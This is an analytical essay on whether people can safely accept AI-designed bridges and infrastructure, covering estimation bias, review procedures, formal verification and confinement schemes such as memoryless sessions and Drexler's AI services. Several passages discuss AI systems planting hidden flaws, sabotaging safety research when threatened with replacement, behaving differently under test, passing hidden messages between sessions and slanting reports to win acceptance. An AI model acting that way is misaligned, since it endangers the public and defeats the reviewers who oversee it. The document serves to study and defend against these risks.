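A test can mislead people even when it has no flaw to exploit. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate. This happens even when the estimates aren't too high on average, because the highest-rated option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

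Suppose an AI produces 1,000 bridge designs, each of which can really carry 20% more than the required load. A simulation estimates each design's safety margin with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The AI recommends the design with the highest estimate.

All 1,000 designs are equally good, so the winner is just the one with the largest error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, in standard deviations:

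(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Suppose 1,000 bridge designs each have a true margin of 20%, and the estimates of those margins have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest overestimate would average 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 points, so the winning bridge would seem to have a margin of about 36%. If the law required 30%, about 23 of the designs would appear to pass, although none of them should.

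| Designs compared | Largest error, in standard deviations | Overstatement with a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points |
| 100 | 2.50 | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 24 points |

The figure for three designs is Smith and Winkler's own example, recounted in *Optimizer's curse*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry. The table shows that even a modest search overstates how good its chosen design is, and that a much larger search adds fairly little to the overstatement, with only 8 points added between a thousand designs and a million.

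Real designs are rarely all equally good, which reduces the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, again found that the disappointment gets smaller as the true values get further apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the figure in the middle column of the table. If the true margins of the 1,000 bridges also have a standard deviation of 5 points, then σ is 7.1 and h² is one half. The winner looks 23 points better than average but is really about 11.5 points better. Choosing it is still right, as long as nobody believes its estimated margin. Any error that all the designs share, such as a simulator overstating the strength of all steel, is in addition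 to this overestimate.

Pass marks create a similar bias. A design that is really 5 points below the required margin, tested with the same 5-point error, passes about one time in six. When it does, the test overstates its margin by 7.6 points on average. If an AI submits ten such designs and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will pass.

These calculations assume errors of a known size. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes an artificial case where the problem is much worse. A predictive model is accurate on the data it has, but the search picks an option from a region with very little data. The model predicts a result close to the best possible, but the actual result is zero. Upper limits like those in the table don't apply here. For infrastructure, this makes a radically new design more worrying than a very long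 search among familiar ones, especially if nobody independently retests the chosen design.

### Flaws put there on purpose

The harms described so far are unintended, but an AI with aims of its own might plant a flaw deliberately, such as a weakness that shows up only in conditions the reviewers are unlikely to test. It would need a reason to do this and enough skill to get the flaw past the reviewers.

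In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models carried out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one when researchers told them to. This shows that they are capable of sabotage in at least some kinds of computer work, but not that they would choose to do it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' choices more directly. A model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, and the tests check whether it sabotages AI safety research. Some scenarios combine safety research with a threat to replace the model. Others keep the threat but give the research an ordinary purpose, such as improving a model's mathematics, and a third set removes much of the pressure. If a model did worse work only when the research concerned safety, the difference would be hard to explain by a general lack of skill.

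Any result on such tests would be hard to generalize to a bridge. The work in the tests is all on a computer, where a model can often run its code and see what happens. A flaw planted in a bridge would have to survive the engineers' calculations, the contractor's changes and years of inspections, and the AI might never find out whether it had worked. The institute also gives its graders notes on what good work looks like in each scenario and how a model might sabotage it. Nobody has such notes for a bridge that an AI has just invented, so a reviewer who found a weak joint could have trouble telling sabotage from an honest mistake.

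Reassuring test results need the same caution, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently in real work, even without planning to. In one experiment in the 2018 collection, a researcher studying self-copying programs moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself too fast. The surviving programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs. They had no aims, and evolved this behavior because selection removed every program that copied too fast during the test.

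### Human designers and more capable AI

Human engineers also forget requirements, fail to ask questions and adjust their designs until a simulator gives the answer they want. Wentworth accepts that his story would work just as well with a human inventor in the garage. But he worries that an AI's ability to design things could grow faster than anyone's ability to notice what is wrong with them.

More capable AI could make missing requirements less common, since it would know more about what people need from a bridge. But that knowledge only helps if the AI also has the context for the task and uses it. Unasked questions will probably become a bigger problem, because fewer people will understand a more complicated design well enough to know what to ask. An AI that volunteers the dangers it knows about would help, but it could overlook some too.

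A capable designer can cause harm by reaching designs far outside the range where the simulator is reliable. Better simulators would reduce this risk, and AI may help build them. Random error is less likely to cause trouble, because faster search makes it only slightly more misleading.

AI differs most from human designers in the risk of deliberate sabotage. A dishonest engineer can damage only a limited number of projects, but one model could put the same flaw into thousands of bridges. A more capable model would also make the flaw harder to find, although nobody knows whether it would be more inclined to plant one. Restricting AI to specified designs leaves fewer requirements to forget and far fewer options to search, but it does little to prevent sabotage, because an AI that only makes parts could still leave a weak weld on purpose.

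## Can people check a design without trusting its designer?

If an AI might have planted a flaw, engineers can't rely on its assurances and have to judge the design itself. Some AI safety researchers doubt that this is possible. They point out that nobody has a fast, foolproof way to analyse a machine's blueprints and confirm that it is safe to build, so even if a superintelligence were sealed off from the world, every blueprint people accepted from it would give it a way to influence what happens outside. If such a method existed, people could build the superintelligence's designs without having to trust it.

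### Rejecting whatever people can't verify

One reply is that people could turn down every design they can't verify. The method would then only have to work on designs simple enough to understand fully, or those of a familiar type with a known check. People would reject many good designs, but that would do less harm than a collapse.

Defenders of the blueprint argument answer that they know of no design that people could check and that would also do what they need. They want the first developers of very capable AI to use it to prevent a catastrophe before a less careful developer causes one, possibly within months and probably within five years. A county that needs a bridge can wait a year for the checks and settle for an ordinary bridge. The case for insisting on a design that people can check is therefore much stronger for infrastructure than for that emergency.

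They also say that if the AI is working against its reviewers, the project has already failed, and human checking adds only a little safety. This point does apply to bridges. Suppose engineers receive 1,000 designs, of which ten are dangerous, and their checks reject 95% of the dangerous designs and 30% of the safe ones. On average, they accept 693 safe designs and half a dangerous one, which is a good result for imperfect checks. But the 95% rate is for honest mistakes, most of which are of a kind the checks can catch. An AI that knew the checks well could choose flaws they miss, and all ten dangerous designs would get through.

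How much useful design the rule allows depends on the AI's role. A standard motorway overbridge on softer ground would pass, because engineers know how to calculate its foundations. A lighter deck for an existing bridge would probably pass if it used ordinary steel and ordinary joints. An estuary crossing in a new material and an unfamiliar shape would probably fail, however good it was, because nobody would know which checks to run. The rule therefore allows most roles that are more limited than open-ended design. It also allows a conservative version of open-ended design, in which the AI can choose any type of bridge that people understand.

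The owner can also ask for a design that is easy to check, with separate beams instead of a single continuous lattice, so that an engineer can analyse each beam on its own. This would probably use more steel, but for most bridges that seems reasonable if it means the owner doesn't have to trust the designer.

### How road authorities approve a bridge

British road authorities already apply a graded version of the rule. Codes of practice, such as the Eurocodes (the European standards for structural design), fix the loads a bridge must carry and the accepted ways of calculating its strength. On motorways and trunk roads, the designer also needs technical approval. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025), a version since superseded, puts each structure into one of four categories, from 0 to 3, based on how complex it is, what would happen if it failed and what it will cost over its life. Higher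 categories require a checker who is more independent of the designer.

Warwickshire County Council's *Table of Structural Categories to CG 300* (2022) turns this into simple limits. Most bridges and culverts with a clear span of less than 3 metres are in category 0, those between 3 and 8 metres in category 1, and those between 8 and 20 metres in category 2. Bridges with a skew of between 25 and 45 degrees are also in category 2. The national boundaries are less rigid, and the approving authority decides each case on its merits.

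Above category 0, the designer normally submits a proposal before the detailed design, setting out the criteria, methods and standards it will follow. The authority examines these and the ground investigation, and settles any disagreement between the designer and the checker. It doesn't review calculations or detailed drawings, even if the designer sends them. Under Standards for Highways, the designer and the checker remain responsible for getting the calculations right, even with the authority's agreement.

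The value of a check depends on how independent the checker is from the designer, and that independence would matter more with an AI designer. Suppose a designer makes a serious mistake in one design in 100, and a checker misses one serious mistake in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the designer's mistakes, about one design in 1,000 goes ahead with a serious mistake. If both use the same AI model, they may share its blind spots, and the rate could be close to one in 100. A firm could technically follow the checking procedure by having two teams run the same model, yet lose most of the benefit.

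The procedure also gives the designer a lot of influence over the check. The designer proposes the category and the independent checker, and supplies the information the authority relies on. The designer decides which hazards to list, since the proposal should include only those that an experienced contractor wouldn't notice or that need special attention. The authority has to agree to the category and, for a category 3 structure, to the checker, but these arrangements are better at catching mistakes than deception. If an AI did the design, people could make those choices themselves. The road authority could choose the checker, and the checker could get the borehole records directly from the drilling company.

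New techniques that the standards don't cover get extra scrutiny. A designer must apply for a departure, explain the technique's benefits and drawbacks, and get approval before using it. A departure usually moves a category 0 or 1 structure up to category 2. The authority accepts certified manufactured products for their intended use without examining how they were made, but any other use requires the full procedure. This is close to trusting familiar types and examining everything else. It works for human designers, who propose departures fairly rarely. An AI that put twenty departures into every bridge could overwhelm the assessors, who would then have to reject most of its ideas unread.

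Approval also covers some requirements that nobody thought to write down. The proposal has to account for heavier future traffic, deliberate damage, leaks from nearby gas and water mains, and the danger the bridge poses to other people's infrastructure. The designer also has to consult the people the project affects. Hobson's bats would probably come up then, because consultation can cover relocating endangered species.

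### Who answers for the design

Engineers' professional bodies mostly treat AI as a tool and leave the responsibility with a person. In *Policy Statement 573* (July 2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) says that AI "cannot be held accountable" and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement in planning, designing, building or operating civil engineering projects. An ASCE article (2025) adds that relying too heavily on AI could tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence, and that they have an ethical duty to think carefully about AI's limits.

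Liability gives engineers a strong reason to reject what they can't understand. An engineer who could lose their licence over a collapse will ask for a simpler joint or a second calculation. An AI has no licence to lose, so its assurance that the joint is sound counts for less than the engineer's. But the incentive works only if the engineer can tell that they don't understand something, so the temptation that ASCE describes is most dangerous when the AI's explanation is clear and plausible but wrong.

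The National Society of Professional Engineers, another American body, wants those who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would put some of the duty on people who can change the AI. It would also divide responsibility between the developer, who knows how the model was trained, and the bridge engineer, who knows the river. If a foundation failed after the AI misread a flood record, each could reasonably say that the other should have caught the mistake.

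Mike Rustell is more sceptical about sign-off in *Could AI design a bridge?* (2025), a blog post for the Institution of Civil Engineers, a British professional body. He lectures in structural engineering and runs a company that sells AI to engineers, and the views are his own. He laughs at the idea that AI will do the design and humans will sign it off, and thinks only people who don't understand design would suggest it. He argues against aiming for full autonomy, because linking several difficult problems together produces a fragile system that nobody can see into. He also points out that the users of a design agent may lack the skills to validate it and would then depend on its maker, which might be a very young company.

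Rustell estimates that analysis and calculation make up only about 15% of design work, while searching for information takes 20% and writing reports 25%. In his example of an ordinary foundation design, the engineer looks for soil values in old emails, tries to remember which of two spreadsheets is the approved one, and sends off the report, then finds that an email contained a factor that changes the answer. A checker who recalculates everything from the soil values in an AI's report would not notice if the AI had taken them from the wrong survey. Independent checking therefore has to start with the site records. Rustell would have the AI list every assumption and data source for each step and link to the raw data, which would make such checking much quicker.

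Rustell expects disputes over AI in construction to be common within three to five years, and liability to be unclear. He suggests that clients pay more for a human engineer partly to have someone to blame when things go wrong.

### What tests can show

Building and testing a product is simpler than evaluating its designer or drawings, and it works well when the product is cheap enough for manufacturers to break hundreds of copies. Testing is a poor way to check bridges, because the acceptable failure rate is so low that a bridge could exceed it and still pass almost every test.

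Suppose a design has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that number has to be below 5%, so the testers need at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

trials without a single failure. For small values of p, this is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
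|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| About 7 in 100,000 | About 42,000 |

The last row is a common Eurocode target for the chance that a structural member fails over 50 years. Each trial would therefore be a bridge that stands for 50 years, with its own weather and traffic. Testing a design to this standard would take about two million bridge-years, and one collapse would mean starting again with more bridges.

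Engineers meet the target with models and margins instead. In the simplest version, the load and the strength each vary around an average, and the reliability index β measures how far apart the averages are:

β = (average strength − average load) / √(σₛ² + σₗ²)

Here σₛ and σₗ are the standard deviations of the strength and the load. If both follow a normal distribution, a β of 3.8 gives a failure chance of about 7 in 100,000. Suppose the greatest load on a girder in 50 years averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 15, and the girder's strength has a standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation is 25, so for a β of 3.8 the average strength has to be 95 units above the average load. That makes it 195 units, nearly twice the average load.

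The weak point is the model that produced the 195. If the true average strength is 10% lower, β falls to about 3.0 and the chance of failure rises to about 1.3 in 1,000, about 17 times the target. Building 29 of these bridges and watching them for 50 years would have only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. A designer that knew where the model overestimates strength could use up most of the margin, and every calculation would still look correct.

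Human designers often make structures stronger than the code requires, because they round up or use the same beam throughout. An AI that looks for the lightest girder with a reliability index (β) of 3.8 would remove that extra strength. Owners who let an AI optimise their bridges should probably require a larger formal safety margin to compensate, at least until they have measured how accurate the strength model is for the new shapes.

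A load test can help people check a design's predictions. Engineers park heavy lorries on a new bridge and record how far it sags. Suppose the model predicted 20 millimetres and the gauges show 26. The bridge is still standing, but it is less stiff than the model predicted, and somebody needs to find out why before trusting the rest of the calculations. Comparing the measured sag with the prediction is far more informative than only checking that the bridge holds. The test still reveals little about fatigue, rust or a river scouring away the foundations, because those take years.

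The same arithmetic applies to tests of the designer, such as the ones Monroe would run before letting an AI design an airliner. If inspectors examined 2,995 test designs and found no sabotage, they could say with 95% confidence that the AI sabotages fewer than one design in 1,000. But this would hold only for tasks the AI treats the same way as the tests, and only for sabotage the inspectors can find.

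### Getting it right the first time

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes how engineers build things that must work at their first real use. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm. He wasn't on its high-reliability projects, but he worked alongside people who built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

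His colleagues knew from the start exactly what the device had to do and what conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration and attempted sabotage. They built models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its components. They then compared the models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests designed to produce as many measurements as possible, because a mismatch could expose an unforeseen problem. Nobody relied on the device until a realistic full-scale test also matched the predictions. Nobody could test the solar instrument inside the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time it got there.

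Byrnes uses a bridge as an example of something this method suits. Its designer knows that it must stay up and not sway more than a certain amount under given wind and traffic. He contrasts it with an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody can write a specification for that, because the AI is valuable for doing things nobody has imagined yet. This is a fairly strong argument for checking the bridge instead of the AI that designed it, since people can specify what they want from a bridge much more exactly than what they want from its designer.

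His method is hard to apply to an open-ended design, though, because the engineers must understand the structure deeply enough to trace its overall strength back to its parts. An AI could design a bridge that meets a clear specification for reasons no human engineer can follow. Byrnes's colleagues would not have accepted that design based on good simulation results alone.

One commenter thought Byrnes was asking too much of safety engineering, because making AI very reliable at narrow tasks would help even if it didn't solve every problem. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail nearly every time in cold rain at high speed. When real conditions differ from test conditions, people need to understand the car to predict what will happen. Similarly, if an AI has designed 3,000 good overbridges, that record is good evidence about its next overbridge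 but weak evidence about its first estuary crossing.

Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud computing systems, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement means spending far more money and giving up more features than the last. Features are lost because engineers have to leave out anything too complicated to prove correct. Highly reliable infrastructure would therefore tend to be simple, even if an AI could think of a more clever design.

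People don't need to get a design right the first time if they can tolerate a few failures. In Wentworth's example of aircraft levers, the pilots' mistakes were obvious and the remedy was cheap. Trial and error fails when the first mistake does too much harm, as with his garage fusion generator, or when nobody notices the mistake. Most small bridges fall between these cases. Inspectors will usually find a bad bearing, and engineers can replace it. But if an AI has put the same hidden weakness into 5,000 bridges, the first collapse comes too late for trial and error to work, because the other 4,999 are already carrying traffic.

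### Proving that a design is safe

Formal verification can cover more cases than anyone could test. Engineers describe a system in mathematics and prove that it can never break a given rule. They have used this method mainly for software and circuits.

For example, suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres, and the water can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute. A controller reads the level every minute and starts to close the inlet valve once the level reaches 9.3 metres. The valve takes two minutes to close. At worst, the water is just below 9.3 metres at one reading, rises to 9.5 by the next, and rises by another 0.4 while the valve closes, stopping at 9.9 metres. This arithmetic covers every possible pattern of inflow, while a million simulated days might miss the worst case.

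Such proofs also don't depend on who wrote the controller. An untrustworthy AI could propose the controller and supply the proof, and an engineer could check each step. For a complicated system, a small program can do the checking. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes proofs that rely on a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The AI does the difficult search, and people have to trust only the checker. Such a checker is the nearest thing to the blueprint analyser that the sceptics say doesn't exist.

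People can already check some kinds of design without trusting the designer. When OpenAI's model rewrote circuits for AMD, ordinary industry software could confirm that each new circuit behaved like the old one. ARIA (2026) explains in a call for proposals that a formal proof confines a system's behaviour to its specification and so removes whole classes of error. The call's main example is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. According to Ammann, components that HACMS had formally verified, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that can carry a crew. She adds that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size, a problem she hopes AI will solve.

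The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, is spending £59m on this approach. Researchers often call the general idea guaranteed safe AI, after a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued for something similar. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme divides the job into a world model, which describes how the relevant part of the world behaves; a specification of the acceptable outcomes; and a proof that the AI's design meets the specification in the world model. In the tank example, the world model is the maximum rise and the closing time, and the specification is that the water stays below 10 metres. For less predictable systems, the specification could limit how much the design raises the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

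The programme has moved away from infrastructure since it began in 2024. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, although it is letting the first round finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA also cancelled an £18m machine-learning project and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

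The programme's main focus is now computer security. In its current call, ARIA is asking teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. The agency attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made general tools and better cyber defence seem more urgent. The programme will therefore produce less evidence that proofs work for power grids before it ends in late 2027, though given the agency's reason, the change isn't evidence that they fail there. Ammann's list of possible later uses includes planning power transmission, running water works and scheduling construction, but not the structural design of bridges or buildings.

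That omission is understandable, because the usual objection to formal verification, that a proof covers only a model of the real system, is much more serious for a bridge than for a program. If the sensor in the water tank reads 0.2 metres too low, the controller starts to close the valve at a true level of up to 9.7 metres, and the water can reach 10.1 metres and overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. A program runs on a machine that people built to follow exact rules, so the model can be very close to reality. A proof about a bridge would need assumptions about soil, welds and flood water, none of which follow exact rules.

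Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specification and the assumptions, but argues that people can concentrate their attention there too. Reading forty assumptions about soil, steel and traffic is much less work than reading ten thousand pages of calculations, and engineers can test many of the assumptions directly. They could also ask for a proof that covers a range of values, such as one showing that the foundation settles by less than 25 millimetres for every soil strength within 20% of the measured one. Ammann would also monitor the finished system and raise an alarm when the measurements no longer fit the model.

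Monitoring helps most when the system can fall back on something safer. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a monitor watches the main controller and a simpler backup can take over. This would suit a power grid or a waterworks. A bridge has no backup, although the owner can close it if the sensors give enough warning. A steel girder that sags for weeks would give that warning, but a brittle weld might break too suddenly.

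Two problems remain even if the model is good. Someone has to confirm that the proof applies to the bridge the contractor actually built, which may differ from the drawings. People will also probably want AI to help write the world model and the specification, which are long and tedious to produce. An AI trying to weaken a bridge could leave out a load and still give a valid proof. Ammann expects that the value of AI in this work will still depend partly on how reliable and well aligned it is. Formal verification therefore greatly reduces how much people have to take on trust, but an engineer still has to check the list of loads for omissions, such as ice.

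### Keeping reviewers alert

All these methods end with people reading something carefully, and people read less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 AI designs a year and one design in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw. The engineer will see a dangerous design once every ten years on average, and by then may be approving designs out of habit.

One proposal is to plant known faults in some of the designs. Airports do something similar, using software that adds guns and knives to X-ray images of ordinary luggage and records whether the screener notices them. If a separate team put a fault into 5% of the bridge designs, the same engineer would have five to find each year. The engineer would have a reason to keep looking, and the firm would learn how good its reviewers are.

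The results also give an estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. Suppose they find 24 of 30 planted faults, or 80%, and also find four real ones. If real faults are equally hard to find, there were probably about five, so about one remains in an approved design. Reviewers who find all 29 of 29 planted faults have shown, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 10% of faults like those. One engineer tested on five planted faults a year would need nearly six years to reach 29, so a firm would have to combine the results of many reviewers.

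The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones. People can plant a missing bolt or an undersized beam, but not a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, which is what a very capable and dishonest designer would choose. A second AI from a different developer might invent subtler faults, and reviewers who missed them would at least learn how much they were missing. The firm would also need a reliable register of every planted fault, kept from the reviewers and the AI that designs the bridges, and a rule that construction can't start until someone has removed every planted fault.

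## How would an AI be confined to bounded work?

Confinement would limit what the AI does, which would leave reviewers less to catch. The main proposals limit different things, such as how long the AI works, which part of the world it plans for, or whether it can act at all, and several would still let it design a bridge.

### Short sessions and copied skills

In the LessWrong commenter's scheme, a robot's control model first learns to copy recordings of people doing a job, such as taking a part out of a cutting machine. It then practises in a simulator using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The commenter wants only enough of this practice to prevent mistakes such as crushing the part, so that the robot's behaviour stays close to what a person would do.

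Hobson worried that a robot that had to move a box across a laboratory might set off a nearby explosive, blowing the box apart but landing most of its remains in the right place. The commenter replied that a robot would do this only if the people in the recordings had used explosives for such a job, or if the simulator had rewarded it.

The amount of extra practice therefore matters a great deal. A common way to limit its effect, which the commenter didn't mention, is to penalise the robot for departing from human behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained robot chooses a method *a* with a probability proportional to

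h(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Here h(a) is how often people choose the method, r(a) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people take a dangerous shortcut one time in a million, and the simulator gives it one point more than the normal method. The robot will take the shortcut about 2% of the time if β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.05. It would never use a method that people never use, however large the reward, but a real neural network rarely gives any method a probability of exactly zero.

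Hobson accepted that having an AI copy people makes it fairly safe, but he thought it would be only about as clever as the people it copied. That limit matters little for unloading a machine, but it would matter more for open-ended design, where much of the appeal of a superintelligence is that it could find designs people wouldn't.

The scheme also splits the work into short, separate sessions. *Does this imply convergence for rampant AGI systems?* describes a fuller version, in which each session receives a description of one very small task, its context, and earlier results in a sparse, fixed format. The AI keeps no memory afterwards, so it can't carry a plan from one job to the next. The context could also have appeared in its training data, so the AI shouldn't be able to tell that its training has finished.

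A fixed format also leaves little room for hidden messages. If a session passes on ten measurements of a worn bearing, each with 1,000 possible values, it can send about 100 bits of information, while a page of ordinary text can carry thousands. Supporters would also switch between models with different training histories, which would make it harder for one session to cooperate secretly with the next.

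Repair work often depends on history, though. A crack that has grown from 4 to 9 millimetres in a year is more alarming than one that has measured 9 millimetres for a decade. People could keep the inspection records themselves and give each session the relevant ones, but letting the AI keep its own notes would be more convenient. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* predicts that developers will give AI agents lasting memory, since a person who couldn't learn would be hard to employ for knowledge work. An agent with memory can pick up new beliefs and habits, so tests done before it started work would gradually become less informative.

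The commenter would also prevent the AI from spending money directly. The AI that talks to the engineers could request materials, but a separate, tested system with human-written components and an automatic review would place the orders. This should stop obviously strange purchases, but it is less suited to custom parts, which Hobson said real workers often order from other manufacturers, because the ordering system would have to judge whether an unfamiliar part was reasonable.

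Finally, a simulator would run alongside the robot and predict what its cameras will show next. If the prediction errors build up, perhaps because a bolt has started to dissolve, the robot would call a human supervisor. Hobson pointed out that this alarm would miss any harm the simulator predicts correctly. In his example, the fastest way to do some maintenance is to open a vacuum chamber, which fires a small nut out of the window like a bullet. The simulator predicts the nut's path, so the alarm wouldn't go off. A person who read "open vacuum valve 6" in the plan would probably miss the danger too.

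Hobson concluded that people who do a job themselves need to find only one sensible plan, while people who delegate it to an AI have to rule out every mad one. Having the AI copy human behaviour solves this problem fairly well for familiar work. A robot that has practised on 100 kinds of bolt can probably manage one that falls between them. Copying works less well for an unusual substation, where the robot would have few human examples to follow.

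### A boundary in the AI's model of the world

The fusion proposal that began the exchange, in *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach?*, is more abstract. It assumes that the AI's model of the world consists of variables that have a location and a meaning people can recognise, such as the temperature of a particular pipe. The questioner admitted this was a big assumption.

People would start by choosing a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a region from everything else. Once the AI knows the values of these variables, more information about the outside doesn't help it predict the inside:

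P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

For a power plant, the blanket might include the flow in the water pipe, the current in the power cable, the heat passing through the walls, and whatever goes through the gate. A distant storm can affect the plant only by changing one of these. The blanket also has to include some of the motors and valves that the AI controls.

People then write a simple program specifying that the plant should take in water and put out helium and electricity. In the model, they replace everything inside the blanket with this program. This borrows a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who studies cause and effect by overriding part of a model and working out what would follow. The AI then chooses actions that make the real site behave like the altered model.

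Suppose the program produces 100 megawatts of electricity and two grams of helium an hour, which is roughly what a fusion plant of that size would make. The AI could score each plan by its mismatch with the program:

mismatch = Σ wᵢ × (predicted flowᵢ − program's flowᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ sets how much each flow matters. An empty site has a large mismatch because it produces nothing, and a working reactor has a small one. But the battery and leaking balloon that Hobson suggested could also have a small mismatch for a while. An ordinary party balloon holds about two grams of helium, and a large battery can supply 100 megawatts for an hour.

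A longer period would make this trick impractical, because storing a year of electricity would take an 876 gigawatt-hour battery. But the AI would then have to plan at least a year ahead, which would weaken one of the limits that make bounded work attractive.

The choice of flows matters just as much. If the score counts only water, helium and electricity, the AI can ignore a radiation leak, as Hobson feared. People could instead count every flow across the boundary. The program releases no radiation, so any leak would make a plan score worse, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But the program releases no waste heat either, and a real power plant usually gives off more heat than electricity. People would have to add the heat to the program and decide how much river warming is as bad as a trace of radiation. Counting every flow therefore covers some forgotten hazards, but people still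 have to write much of the specification.

Other respondents objected that the AI's model won't stay the same. One said that nothing would stop the AI from building a better model of its own, and that an AI prevented from doing so would be little more useful than whatever had produced the original model. The respondent expected the AI to then improve itself and exploit a flaw in the set-up.

A milder version of the problem could arise at an ordinary plant. Suppose the original model treats the floor as watertight, and the AI later learns that water seeps through it into a nearby well. The boundary no longer separates the plant from its surroundings, and the program doesn't account for seepage. Somebody has to translate the old goal into the new model without changing its meaning, a problem researchers call ontology identification.

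The planner might also have aims that people didn't give it. The scheme describes the goal in detail but assumes that the AI's planning pursues only that goal. A Markov blanket is only a boundary in a model, so it wouldn't physically stop a planner with another aim from acting outside the plant.

One respondent thought a system limited in time and space could be safe if people and other AI systems reviewed its plans before anyone used them, but doubted that people would keep to such limited uses. Another critic accepted that the scheme might produce a fusion plant, but asked how that would help humanity change course. That objection matters less if the goal is only to supply a town with electricity.

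### Services that include design

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes limiting an AI's task without limiting its knowledge. He suggests that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, turns one text into another and then stops. Knowing a great deal about history and engineering might help it translate better, but wouldn't give it any reason to act outside that task.

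Drexler's services include engineering design. In his outline, one part of the system discusses the project with people in ordinary language and sketches, and another turns the discussion into formal requirements. The central part generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against those requirements. A shared library stores useful results for later projects. People and other AI systems compare the proposals before anyone builds one.

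He argues that none of these parts has the job of improving itself or steering the world's future. Developers train each part to do its own task efficiently, so any effort it spends on something else should count against it. He also thinks people would want to supervise the design process anyway, since that is how they get the bridge they want.

A design service could still learn to mislead its clients. Drexler proposes scoring its advice by what would happen if the client accepted it, regardless of how likely the client is to accept. Suppose a bridge is worth 10 points if built. The client accepts the design half the time when the report mentions its high maintenance costs, and 90% of the time when the report omits them. If the score depends on what actually happens, the report that mentions the costs averages 5 points and the one that omits them averages 9. Under Drexler's rule, both reports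 score 10, so the service gains nothing by hiding the costs. He concedes that competition between providers could still favour persuasive advice over good advice.

A harder problem is that a service can finish quickly and still produce something with very large effects. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised this in the comments on Rohin Shah's summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He asked why a service with a limited task, such as planning a cure for cancer, couldn't produce a plan that involved wiping out humanity and deceiving anyone who might object. He was imagining that someone had removed the human reviewer and sent the plans straight to a machine.

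Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then be "one level up", in the plan rather than the service's own aims. He thought this should make them easier to notice and correct, but admitted he couldn't really say why. He and Wei Dai eventually agreed that the point was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

Shah's reply is somewhat persuasive for infrastructure. An AI might take an hour to design a dam that will stand for a century, but the drawings have no effect until people build it, and engineers can spend a year checking them first. Drexler's limits do little to reduce that checking, though, because the time the service spends on a design doesn't indicate how dangerous the dam could be.

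### Can people divide the work?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a collection of limited services could compete with a single, more general agent. He thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that works well.

He points out that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Designing an estuary crossing is similarly hard to divide. Moving one pier changes the span, the foundations, the room for ships and the way the river scours its bed, so a service that designs only foundations may need to reopen decisions that belong to several other services.

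Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might consist of modules. He objects to requiring people to specify or even understand each module's job, because AI systems that learn their own internal divisions already tend to do better. Some service would also have to coordinate the rest. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a complicated plan for a long time, which makes it look much more like the agent that Drexler hopes to avoid.

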